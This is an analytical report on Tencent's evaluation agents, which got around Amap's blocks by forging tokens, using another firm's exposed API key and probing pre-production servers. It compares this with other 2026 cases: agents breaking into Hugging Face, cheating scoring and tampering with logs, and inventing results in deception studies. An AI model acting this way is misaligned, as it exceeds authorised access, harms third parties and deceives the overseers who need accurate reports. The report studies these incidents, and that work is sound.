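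## Were the agents rogue, and how serious was the incident?

The agents were rogue in the Swarmchasers' sense, but the incident was minor compared with others in 2026. The Swarmchasers call an agent rogue if it acts outside its intended scope or completes a task in an unintended way, The Straits Times reported. That definition covers actions ranging from reading a saved copy of a web page to breaking into a server. There is no evidence that Tencent's agents broke into anything. Their most troubling known action was using another company's API key, because their task was harmless and didn't require it.

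### The dispute over the word

National Business Daily's unnamed source told 岳 that the agents had done nothing abnormal and were only looking for ways to finish the task. The source and the Swarmchasers differ mostly over how to judge the agents' behaviour, rather than over the facts. The source was describing how agents usually behave, whereas the Swarmchasers compare what the agents did with what their operator wanted. Behaviour can therefore be normal for an agent and still be rogue by the Swarmchasers' definition.

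The definition of "rogue" depends on what the operator intended, so outsiders could only guess whether it applied until 16 October, when Tencent called some of the browsing unintended. That largely settles that some of the agents' actions were rogue, but not which ones.

One objection to "rogue" is that it suggests a machine with plans of its own. 钛媒体 notes that many reports called the incident a case of AI out of control, although the Swarmchasers had made clear that acting outside a task does not mean an AI has an agenda. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, raised a different objection about agents that misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks calling that rogue can obscure the human decisions that made it possible.

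Mitchell's objection partly applies to Tencent. Its staff chose questions whose answers were behind Amap's protections, and they gave the agents web access and the means to run code. Those decisions explain why the agents kept getting blocked. They explain less well why some agents picked up a stranger's credentials, since there is no sign that anyone asked them to hack. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a description that fits better. He sees agents repeatedly choosing routes that looked useful but that their operators had not authorised.

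### Intent, authorisation and harm, action by action

The agents were apparently trying to answer their questions, and nothing in the published records suggests another aim. Some of the circumvention was still deliberate in a limited sense, because a program that replaces the function generating a security token has hardly any purpose except to get past the check. But the agents may have treated the check as a technical fault rather than a refusal. The Swarmchasers could not tell, because they had the agents' programs but not their reasoning. Anthropic could read its model's reasoning when it investigated its own incidents.

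Tencent could allow its agents to do anything on its own machines, but it could not give them permission to use another company's key or Alibaba's test servers. If the agents were told to use whatever they could find, they followed instructions but still acted without authorisation, and most of the blame would shift to whoever wrote the instructions.

An ordinary scraper, meaning a program somebody writes to copy data from websites, is a useful comparison:

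| Action | Would an ordinary scraper do it? | Had the outside owner allowed it? | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a saved page through a page reader | Often | The page reader had; Amap had not | Five sets of entrance shares |
| Running programs in a public scanner's browser | Rarely | The scanner is open to all, but for checking links | Mostly failures |
| Imitating security tokens | Sometimes | No | Amap rejected them |
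| Using another company's key and security code | Only if its author supplied them | No | Place details, and possibly a bill for the company |
| Probing pre-production servers | Hardly ever | No | No recorded response |

Reading a saved page is the easiest action to defend. Page readers are made to fetch pages for programs, anyone can see the figures in a browser, and this might well count as a good answer in a test of browsing ability. Reading the saved page was rogue only if Tencent wanted the agents to use Amap's live page or to stop when Amap refused them. Amap had reason to object, because it was trying to keep automated visitors away from that data, but it would have had the same reason to object to thousands of ordinary scrapers.

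Using the exposed key is different, because Amap had issued it to one company. A scraper uses a stranger's key only if its author puts one in, so a person made that choice. In Tencent's test, the model apparently found the key and used it without a person making that choice. The normal course would have been to pay for a key or ask the operator for one, and an agent that can do neither should report that it is stuck. "Nothing beyond normal behaviour" is hard to accept as a description of this action, unless it means only that agents often do such things.

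Probing a pre-production server also goes beyond ordinary scraping, which usually follows links or works through a list of known pages. A security tester might look for weaker servers behind a public site, but only with the owner's permission. Some of the addresses could be found through public searches, which makes the agents' attempts less sophisticated than they sound but no more welcome.

钛媒体 ranks the workarounds by how far they overstepped and places the pre-production servers above the keys. That order makes sense if the workarounds are judged by where the agents were trying to go, since outsiders were not supposed to be on those servers at all. Judged by results, the key was worse, because it worked and may have cost an uninvolved company money.

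The known harm was small in every case. The agents sent Amap at least 35,300 requests in about a week, an average of three or four a minute. Even with most of them falling on one day, that would be a very small load for a service with nearly a billion monthly users. The company's bill for the key was probably tiny. urlquery.net ran a few thousand jobs it had not meant to offer. The entrance shares are combined figures, and there is no sign that the agents obtained anyone's personal data. The main uncertainty is whether the pre-production servers returned anything.

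The agents differed from a scraper mainly in who made the decisions. Commercial scrapers also use intermediaries and imitate browsers, on a far larger scale, but a person has to program each method. Here the agents apparently came up with all five kinds of workaround from one general instruction, and the operator may not have known about any of them at the time.

### Fleet or swarm?

Coordination would have made the incident more serious, because any agent's discovery could then have helped all the others. Perez and colleagues looked for three signs of it on urlquery.net and in the inboxes:

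- an agent reading back an inbox, which could let it collect a message from another agent;
- a shared channel where several agents wrote to one another;
- synchronised changes, with many runs switching method at once, as they might after receiving a message.

They found none of these. The agents behaved alike, with up to 14 runs working in parallel on the same kind of question. Eicher and colleagues attributed this to shared goals and presumably shared architectures, and also found that the agents seemed to share inputs. Neither is evidence of communication, because many copies of a model given the same instructions and tools will often write similar programs and make the same mistakes without any contact.

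The reused programs are a harder case, because information did pass between runs. But the later runs could have taken it from urlquery.net's public records, and the first agent need not have intended anyone to read it. The Swarmchasers reserve "swarm" for agents that coordinate explicitly, which excludes such copying. Copying can still resemble weak coordination in its effect, since a method that works in one run can turn up in another the next day.

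The search could have missed messages that agents exchanged through Tencent's proxy, either on a site that nobody checked or in an inbox that had already expired. Eicher and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no evidence of real-time coordination. The agents' inefficiency is stronger evidence against coordination than the absence of messages, because agents that shared their results would probably have switched within hours to the page reader that worked on 4 October.

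An article in the Chinese outlet 字母榜 says that Tencent's agents communicate with one another and presents this as a difference from Anthropic's agents. It gives no evidence, and the claim conflicts with the researchers' findings and with Tencent's statement, which the article quotes.

The researchers resisted the word "swarm" from the start, TechCrunch reported in a passage quoted by Slashdot. "Fleet" is the better word, though they do not use it quite consistently. Eicher and colleagues write that previous rogue agent incidents all involved swarms, and later refer to earlier public cases of agent "fleets". The claim about swarms is true of the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki, but too broad for 2026 as a whole, since Anthropic found no coordination between the agents in its incidents, according to 字母榜.

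The distinction affects how an operator can respond. OpenAI's agents had used an internal software service as a message board. OpenAI researchers said at a conference covered by Scientific American that the agents re-created the board by another method after the company rebuilt the system, revoked credentials and deleted the original. Tencent, by contrast, could deal with each run separately, and stopping one would not have prompted the others to reorganise.

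### Other incidents of 2026

The cases below differ in almost every respect, including how much their operators have published.

| Operator and period | Target | Access gained | Known harm | Who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent, September–October | Amap | Protected map data, some of it with another company's key | Very small | Outside volunteers, while the agents were running |
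| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face | Code running on several servers, full control of one | Theft of some non-public data | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| OpenAI, spring and summer | An abandoned German wiki | Thousands of edits to public pages | A hijacked site, and help with cheating on tests | Outside researchers, months later |
| OpenAI, April–June | A United Nations statistics site | Repeated attempts to get data the site would not supply | Unwanted requests | Outside researchers |
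| OpenAI, announced in September | An Australian government health portal | A breach of the portal | Not specified | Announced by Australia |
| Anthropic, disclosed by autumn | Whoever received a false homicide tip | None reported | A false report of a killing | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| Google, confirmed in September | Three companies | Unauthorised entry to their systems | Not specified | Confirmed by Google |
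| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Three organisations | Unauthorised entry to their systems | Includes a malicious package that 15 systems installed | Anthropic, in a review of old tests |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported in August | Open-source developers and others | None through the rejected code | No evidence of harm to anyone | The institute's general monitoring |

The Hugging Face break-in is the usual comparison. 观察者网 reports that OpenAI had set its agents a cybersecurity test in which they had to exploit particular software flaws to obtain a marker, without direct internet access. The research institute METR found that about 700 agents, not one or two as previously believed, had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR investigated with Redwood Research, a non-profit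 that studies AI risks. According to Greenblatt's summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

That is far more serious than anything at Tencent, but the two cases began in similar ways. Both groups of agents were stuck. 字母榜 reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Tencent's questions were easy for a person but nearly impossible to answer with the agents' tools. Both groups also picked up credentials that other people had left exposed. The ones OpenAI's agents found let them change material on Hugging Face, while the key Tencent's agents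 found gave access to a map service. Part of the difference in harm therefore comes from what the credentials allowed, rather than from greater restraint by Tencent's agents.

字母榜 puts more emphasis on the difference in style, comparing OpenAI's agents to someone who blows up a wall and Tencent's to someone who walks around it. This comparison understates what Tencent's agents did. They made many attempts on Amap's tokens and some on Alibaba's test servers, all of which failed. The tasks also differed, since OpenAI had asked its agents to attack software and Tencent had asked its agents about parks.

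A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's agents, which tried from mid-April to late June to get figures from the statistics site of UN Trade and Development. When the site refused, they sent requests through other people's tools and disguised search terms to get past its checks, according to 字母榜. As in Tencent's case, they sought facts from a site that would not supply them and used a public scanner to get round the refusal. Howard-Jones's study of the UN site covered about six times as many scans as there were submissions in the Amap case.

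The German wiki incident was worse in a different way, because its agents were trading answers to a timed test, according to Axios, and sharing ways to evade OpenAI's restrictions and cover up what they had done, according to 字母榜. Tencent's agents labeled themselves "claude", but there is no sign they were trying to hide from their operator. The researchers who exposed the wiki later added ten more websites to their report. OpenAI maintains that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

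Anthropic's false homicide tip shows that an agent can cause trouble without entering any system. The Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions the tip without giving details, but a false tip of that kind could waste investigators' time or bring suspicion on an innocent person. Google's model entered the three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to 岳. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) mentions Australia's statement in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Like the Hugging Face agents, both entered other organizations' systems, and the evidence does not show that Tencent's agents did so.

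Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company found by reviewing transcripts of earlier tests. In July, two months before Tencent's test, Anthropic encouraged other AI laboratories to do the same. Such a review might have revealed a proxy that let agents use browsers elsewhere, though it would not have caught the Amap agents in advance.

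The UK's AI Security Institute ran the test closest in design to Tencent's. It was evaluating other companies' models and had deliberately given them internet access. Across 122 runs with seven models, it counted 19 actions outside the test's scope, in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 created false identities and pressed a real developer to approve malicious code, which the developer rejected. Some of the prompts were faulty, and the institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Even so, agents went outside the test's scope in some runs where they could have finished the task as intended.

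The institute had no purpose-built real-time monitoring, although its general monitoring detected unusual traffic. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the shared failure in incidents that otherwise had different causes. Tencent compares badly with the institute on monitoring, because volunteers noticed Tencent's agents and there is no public sign that the company noticed them first.

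The Amap case belongs near the bottom of the table for access and harm. Reuters judged it less egregious than the American cases. Elasky, who co-led the investigation and had little reason to play the incident down, told 岳 that the agents did not seem to have broken into other systems and that the scale was far smaller than at Hugging Face.

### Experiments with Chinese models

On 29 September, the day after Tencent's agents first appeared in the Amap records, Reuters published Baptista and Chen's review of research on agents powered by Chinese models. They drew on more than 200 documents and interviews with a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. They identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents deceived people, copied themselves or challenged restrictions. They found no case in which such an agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself or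 evaded a shutdown.

Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many of which the researchers had designed to provoke failures. Non-Chinese developers built some of the agents on Chinese models. The review can therefore show that these models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

One of the experiments, from March, simulated bidding for customer contracts. The researchers told each agent what its product could do and what the customer required, then asked it to bid. The agents made at least one false claim in 88% of the sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88% with Moonshot's Kimi-K2. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. Adding 20 points to any of these percentages would exceed 100%, so either the percentages already include the increase or it refers to another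 measure. American models produced similar results.

A study from December 2025 is closer to the Amap case. It tested 11 agents, using Chinese and American models, on 200 tasks of five types, with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. Instead of admitting failure, agents with models from both countries often guessed, substituted other sources, simulated results or fabricated files.

Tencent's agents substituted other sources when Amap blocked them. Whether they also guessed or made up a percentage is unknown, because Tencent has not published their answers. This matters a good deal in judging the incident, because inventing a figure would deceive the operator, whereas trying several routes and then reporting failure would only be persistent. Tencent could find out by comparing the submitted answers with what the agents had retrieved.

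*Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) also reports that agents copied themselves. The Amap records show nothing similar. The many parallel runs are not evidence of self-copying, since an evaluation normally starts many runs.

Models can also recognise that they are in a test, which makes their good behaviour there harder to trust. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that on Neo Research's measure of test awareness, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%, DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus nearly 80%, the highest score. GLM is one of the models whose code resembled that of Tencent's agents, and some of those agents believed they were in a test. But a zoo question is not obviously a safety test, and an agent that recognised it as an exam might just have tried harder to find the answer.

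Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Baptista and Chen that the Chinese examples show the same warning signs as American ones, in less capable systems, and are not particularly dangerous now. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned that nobody knew whether China had had incidents like the one at Hugging Face, since companies might not report them. The Amap case supports his caution. Outsiders published a full report on it about two weeks after his comment, and Tencent acknowledged it two days later.

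### Is the problem specific to Tencent?

Eicher and colleagues do not believe the problem is unique to Tencent, and the evidence supports them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had incidents in which agents overstepped their limits during tests. METR has documented dozens more across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If Tencent's statement is right, its agents also ran on other developers' models, so their tendency to look for ways around blocks did not come from Tencent's training.

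Even the use of the exposed key has a close parallel. 字母榜 reports that Anthropic, in a report of 9 October, described models that took access tokens from files a website sends to browsers and used them to get data that normally costs money. Like Tencent's agents, those models seem to have treated being able to read a credential as permission to use it.

Many of the other cases come from cybersecurity tests, and Mitchell argues that agents in such tests attack things because they are told to. Tencent's test and the scans of the UN site are evidence that this is not the full explanation, because those agents were looking up facts. The Amap case also may not be an independent example. If some of the agents really were Claude, it would add another Anthropic incident to the list, but if they ran on GLM, it would extend the pattern to a company not already on it.

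It is unclear from the public record whether Tencent's agents overstepped more often than others. The attempts on pre-production servers concerned 30 of about 220 places, or 14%, while the British institute found out-of-scope actions in 8% of its runs. But the tasks and definitions differ, and Tencent may have run each question several times. Tencent's case does seem distinct in combining a proxy that let agents reach borrowed browsers, questions that depended on a site that blocked the agents, and monitoring that apparently did not stop them for 11 days.

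Eicher and colleagues go further and write that the case shows that alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend, remains unsolved. The case alone is weak support for that. Nobody outside Tencent knows the instructions, and if they told the agents to get the figure by any means, the models did as their operator asked. The whole series of incidents supports the conclusion better. Hobbhahn argues for it on the grounds that the laboratories have billions of dollars at stake in fixing this behaviour and have not managed it.

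They also predict that operators will find it harder to restrain their models as capabilities grow. The evidence from Amap is mixed so far. The sandbox held, Amap rejected the homemade tokens, and simple network rules might have prevented much of the activity. But the harm stayed small largely because most of the agents' attempts failed, and a more capable model might have succeeded.

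## How did companies, the press and observers respond?

Alibaba declined to comment, and Tencent's only known statement is its short post of 16 October. Most commentary came from the investigators and journalists, and some of the journalists' headlines overstated the evidence. Coverage up to 22 October reports no action by a Chinese regulator.

### Alibaba and the other companies

Alibaba told Reuters it had no comment, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. It had some reasons to stay quiet. Amap's checks had mostly worked, and a complaint would have drawn attention to the cases where they failed. Amap also wants business from agent developers, and 钛媒体 reported that it had recently launched a data platform for them. But Alibaba may simply have preferred to deal with Tencent in private.

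The articles by Reuters, 岳, 观察者网 and 钛媒体 contain no comment from urlquery.net, Anthropic or Zhipu. The company whose API key the agents used has not commented either, and may not know that it was involved. In late September, Transluce had publicised agents' use of urlquery.net's scanner, which gave the site some warning. The scanner was still running the Tencent agents' programs in October, so urlquery.net had either left this use open or failed to stop it.

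Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a summit in Dublin on 14 October, the day the full report came out, that the recent intrusions by AI agents were an early warning for the whole industry. 岳 quotes him at the end of the article on Tencent, but nothing in the quotation suggests that he had the Tencent case in mind. Google had confirmed an intrusion by its own model a month earlier.

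### ByteDance's safety unit

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and another of Tencent's rivals, set up an AI safety unit in the same week. The Chinese outlet The Paper broke the news on 13 October, citing an internal email, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The unit, called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, belongs to Seed, ByteDance's AI research team. On 15 October, ByteDance was recruiting ten researchers worldwide for the unit, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

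The unit's main job is to keep models' behaviour in line with human intentions and safety limits. Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门* (2026) adds that it will work on the safety of agent models and on preventing models from contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* repeats The Paper's description of Seed as the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up such a department, though other Chinese laboratories may do the same work without a separate department.

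There is no evidence that ByteDance acted because of Tencent's agents. It could have, since the Swarmchasers' preliminary report had been public for nine days, but a large company would rarely plan a new department that quickly. ByteDance had also begun reorganising its safety work by August, when TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department on the same level as Seed. The reasons ByteDance gave in October were general ones about models becoming more capable. AsiaOne connects the hiring to growing scrutiny of agents in China and the United States, which is a more likely common cause.

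It is also unclear whether a unit like this would have prevented what happened at Tencent. ByteDance's unit is meant to make ByteDance's own models safer. Tencent says it was evaluating other companies' models, and the unnamed person close to the company told the Swarmchasers that a separate evaluation team ran the project. A safety department would have helped only if it had a say in that team's sandbox and instructions.

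### What the investigators made of it

By 15 October, a post by Ethan Elasky, who helped lead the investigation, had 850,000 views, according to 岳. Elasky played down the scale of the incident compared with the Hugging Face break-in. Jonathan Elsworth Eicher, another of the investigation's leaders, called the case a useful warning that such incidents really happen and are not just OpenAI's marketing. He also said that this behaviour is a general property of these agents and will continue.

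The remark about marketing addresses a real suspicion. A company that announces that its model broke out of a test also advertises the model's capability, so a sceptic can discount the announcement. The Tencent case is harder to discount because outsiders found the agents, and Tencent confirmed the activity only afterwards and attributed the behaviour to other companies' models. Tencent had almost nothing to gain from the publicity. The Swarmchasers did benefit from the attention, but others could check much of their evidence in public records.

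Eicher's prediction that the behaviour will recur does not depend on models getting worse. Agents regularly run into blocked pages, and a model that has learned to persist will often look for another way in. Most of those attempts will probably do little harm, as in this case. His view is compatible with Elasky's, since the same habit can be harmless or serious depending on what the agent finds. Eicher's claim that the habit is universal rests mostly on the other cases of 2026.

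According to a commentary by 字母AI that 钛媒体 published, the researchers did not know what to make of the agents' politeness, which may have slowed them down, but found it touching.

### The international press

Early international coverage was about Tencent's rivalry with Alibaba. On 7 October, before Tencent had said anything, Downing put "rival Alibaba's maps" in the headline. After 16 October, the main news was Tencent's admission, which Reuters led with in a cautious report.

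Other outlets dropped some of this caution when they retold the story. Reuters wrote that the case "appears to be" the first known one, and that the Swarmchasers had found no evidence that the agents breached Amap's main safeguards. *China’s Tencent warns AI agents aren’t browsing the web as expected* (2026), in The News International, states as fact that the case is the first and that the agents did not breach the safeguards. The first change makes the story bigger and the second favours Tencent, so the article was probably just careless. The headline is worse, because it turns Tencent's acknowledgement of a problem with its own agents into a warning about AI agents.

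By 20 October coverage was focusing on the conversation with the agents. Amir wrote in the subheading that researchers had hidden a message and "the agents wrote back", which is accurate and makes clear that the researchers started the exchange. Two days later Udinmwen devoted a whole headline to the agents' thanks. This emphasis gives readers little idea of what the agents did to Amap or of the exposed key, though it is understandable, since the conversation is the strangest part of the story and the easiest to follow.

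An American radio programme, Here & Now, interviewed one of the investigators. The summary in KASU's *Swarmchaser describes hunting down rogue AI bots* (2026) describes the group as searching for AI systems that have "broken free of restrictions". That phrase doesn't fit Tencent's agents well, because they stayed in their sandbox and used the proxy Tencent had given them. It may fairly describe what the group hopes to find.

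### The Chinese press

Chinese coverage was more divided than international coverage. National Business Daily was the most reassuring. Its headline includes the figure of 35,000 requests and the link to Tencent, but ends with the statement that no intrusion was found. The article quotes the unnamed insider near the top. The headline is accurate, since "not found" leaves open what Alibaba's servers may have returned.

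Other outlets used a much more alarming word, 越狱, which means "jailbreak" or "prison break". 观察者网 put it in quotation marks in its headline, although the article reports no evidence that the agents broke out of Tencent's sandbox or got into Amap's internal systems. 凤凰网科技 also used the word in its headline, and captioned its main picture as showing Tencent Cloud's response to agents that had broken through the sandbox. In English, "jailbreaking" a model usually means persuading it to ignore its safety rules, and there is no sign that anyone did that here either.

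FintecDaily ran a sensational headline saying the agents had "secretly" crawled Amap for 11 days, but warned in the article that this was not an AI waking up and escaping control. "Secretly" is a poor description, since the agents left thousands of records on a public website.

The other theme in Chinese responses was competition between Tencent and Alibaba. 钛媒体 argues that an AI assistant becomes more valuable as it gains access to more real services, so companies will fight over access. This is already happening with the Doubao phone, which runs ByteDance's assistant and was the subject of a Beijing News headline on 14 October. The phone's makers had published a list of apps that the assistant does not operate, including apps linked to Tencent and Alibaba.

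But the rivalry is a weak explanation for why the agents went to Amap, since so little data has almost no commercial value, as 钛媒体 itself points out. It better explains why Tencent would want to test the skill at all, because a model that can get local information from a well-defended site is useful to any company building an assistant for errands.

The commentary by 字母AI was lighter in tone and praised Tencent's agents for being better mannered than American ones, although the agents were polite only in messages to people who were offering them help.

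Some Chinese readers heard of Tencent's response indirectly. 韦 wrote that a reporter at the Beijing News had noticed it on an overseas social media platform on 17 October. Tencent had posted the statement on X, which is blocked in mainland China, so foreign readers were more likely to see it than Chinese ones. 凤凰网科技 reported the news on 16 October. Tencent may have sent some outlets a Chinese text, which would help explain why the versions in circulation differ.

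### Wording that the evidence does not support

Several headlines and summaries contain a specific mistake or leave a false impression:

| Source | Wording | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downing | The proxy's name "pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan models" | The name pointed to a sandbox, which can run any model |
| Amir | Tencent "admits" more than 2,600 attempts on Alibaba's defences | Tencent gave no figure and did not name Alibaba |
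| Udinmwen | Tencent "blamed third-party AI testing" | The models were third-party; the testing was Tencent's |
| The News International | Tencent "warns" about AI agents | Tencent was describing its own evaluation |
| 观察者网 | "Jailbreak" | No known escape from the sandbox |
| 凤凰网科技 | Agents "broke through" the sandbox | Same problem, without quotation marks |

Amir's account is the most misleading about what is established, because it presents the Swarmchasers' count as Tencent's confession. Tencent did not dispute the count, but it has never confirmed it. The count covers attempts to get data, including some ordinary page requests that involved no attempt to get past a defence.

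### Commentators and sceptics

Few independent experts have commented on this case specifically. Reuters quoted none in its 16 October report, and 岳 relied on the investigators and the insider. Public understanding of the incident therefore comes almost entirely from the people who found it and the company responsible.

Thorbecke (2026) makes the clearest outside argument in a Bloomberg Opinion column, *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*. She argues that AI companies should invest more in discovering and tracking what their agents do, and above all in disclosing it. Her headline calls the AI Chinese, which is uncertain because nobody has named the models, but her argument does not depend on that. Her argument also implies a gap in Tencent's response, because access controls and monitoring would help the company detect such behaviour but would not oblige it to tell anyone.

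Fuller disclosure would help the owner of the exposed key and the models' developers, but a company that discloses an incident gets bad headlines it could usually avoid by keeping quiet. Tencent spoke only after the Swarmchasers had published, when silence would no longer have kept the story out of the news. Its post is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies are becoming more open. A company reporting an incident that no outsider had found would be stronger evidence.

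字母AI, writing in 钛媒体, cites more technical advice from Simon Willison, an independent software developer and writer, without making clear whether he was discussing Tencent. He recommends that laboratories check what their sandboxes can reach and design evaluations that the open web is less likely to contaminate. Tencent's questions show how contamination can happen. They were good questions partly because only Amap had the answers, but the figure of 71% for the north gate of Chengdu Zoo is now in news articles, where a model can find it with a search engine. 字母AI adds that the agents' traces could end up in the training data of future models. That is possible, but a few thousand scan records would be a tiny part of such data.

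In a September article on the technology site Techdirt, before the Tencent agents had started, Moody (2026) objected to the word "rogue". He called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait and hides important issues. The same article discusses researchers' calls to slow AI development, so he was not dismissing the risks. The Swarmchasers' definition addresses part of his objection because it doesn't require the agents to have intentions. But headlines use the word without the definition, and a reader who sees only "rogue AI" will probably imagine an escape.

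### Regulators and the law

None of the full reports by Reuters, 岳, 观察者网 or 钛媒体 includes a statement from a Chinese official or a lawyer's opinion. American companies were under more visible pressure at the time. On 15 October, The News International ran a headline about the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic over AI safety incidents and harm to consumers.

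钛媒体 argues that platforms' rules, the division of responsibility and the ability to monitor agents have not advanced beyond the era of web scrapers. This is only partly right about the law, because two existing Chinese measures apply whether a programmer or a model chose the method. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, prohibits a business from using improper means, such as evading technical protections, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, where this harms the other business and disrupts competition. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, require organisations that collect data with automated tools to assess the effect on the service they visit, and forbid illegal intrusion into other people's networks.

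How these rules would apply to Tencent is less certain. The agents imitated security tokens, which looks like an attempt to evade technical protections, but they apparently obtained nothing that way. They did obtain data by reading a saved copy, which did not involve defeating a check. In both cases Alibaba would have to show harm, which would be difficult because only five sets of entrance figures are known to have been obtained. The company whose key the agents used might have a separate complaint, because accidentally publishing a key does not give strangers permission to use it, but its loss was probably very small. The servers were also in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, and many of the requests reached Amap from urlquery.net's machines.

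Existing rules give the least guidance on how to divide responsibility between an evaluator and a model's developer. Tencent ran the agents, so it would be the natural target of any claim. Whether it could pass some of the blame to the developer would depend on any contract between them and on what Tencent had told the agents to do.

The known coverage ends on 22 October and includes no mention of a follow-up statement from Tencent, legal action by Alibaba or further findings about these agents. Any of these could have come later. Alibaba in particular would have needed time to check Amap's logs before deciding whether it had grounds for complaint.
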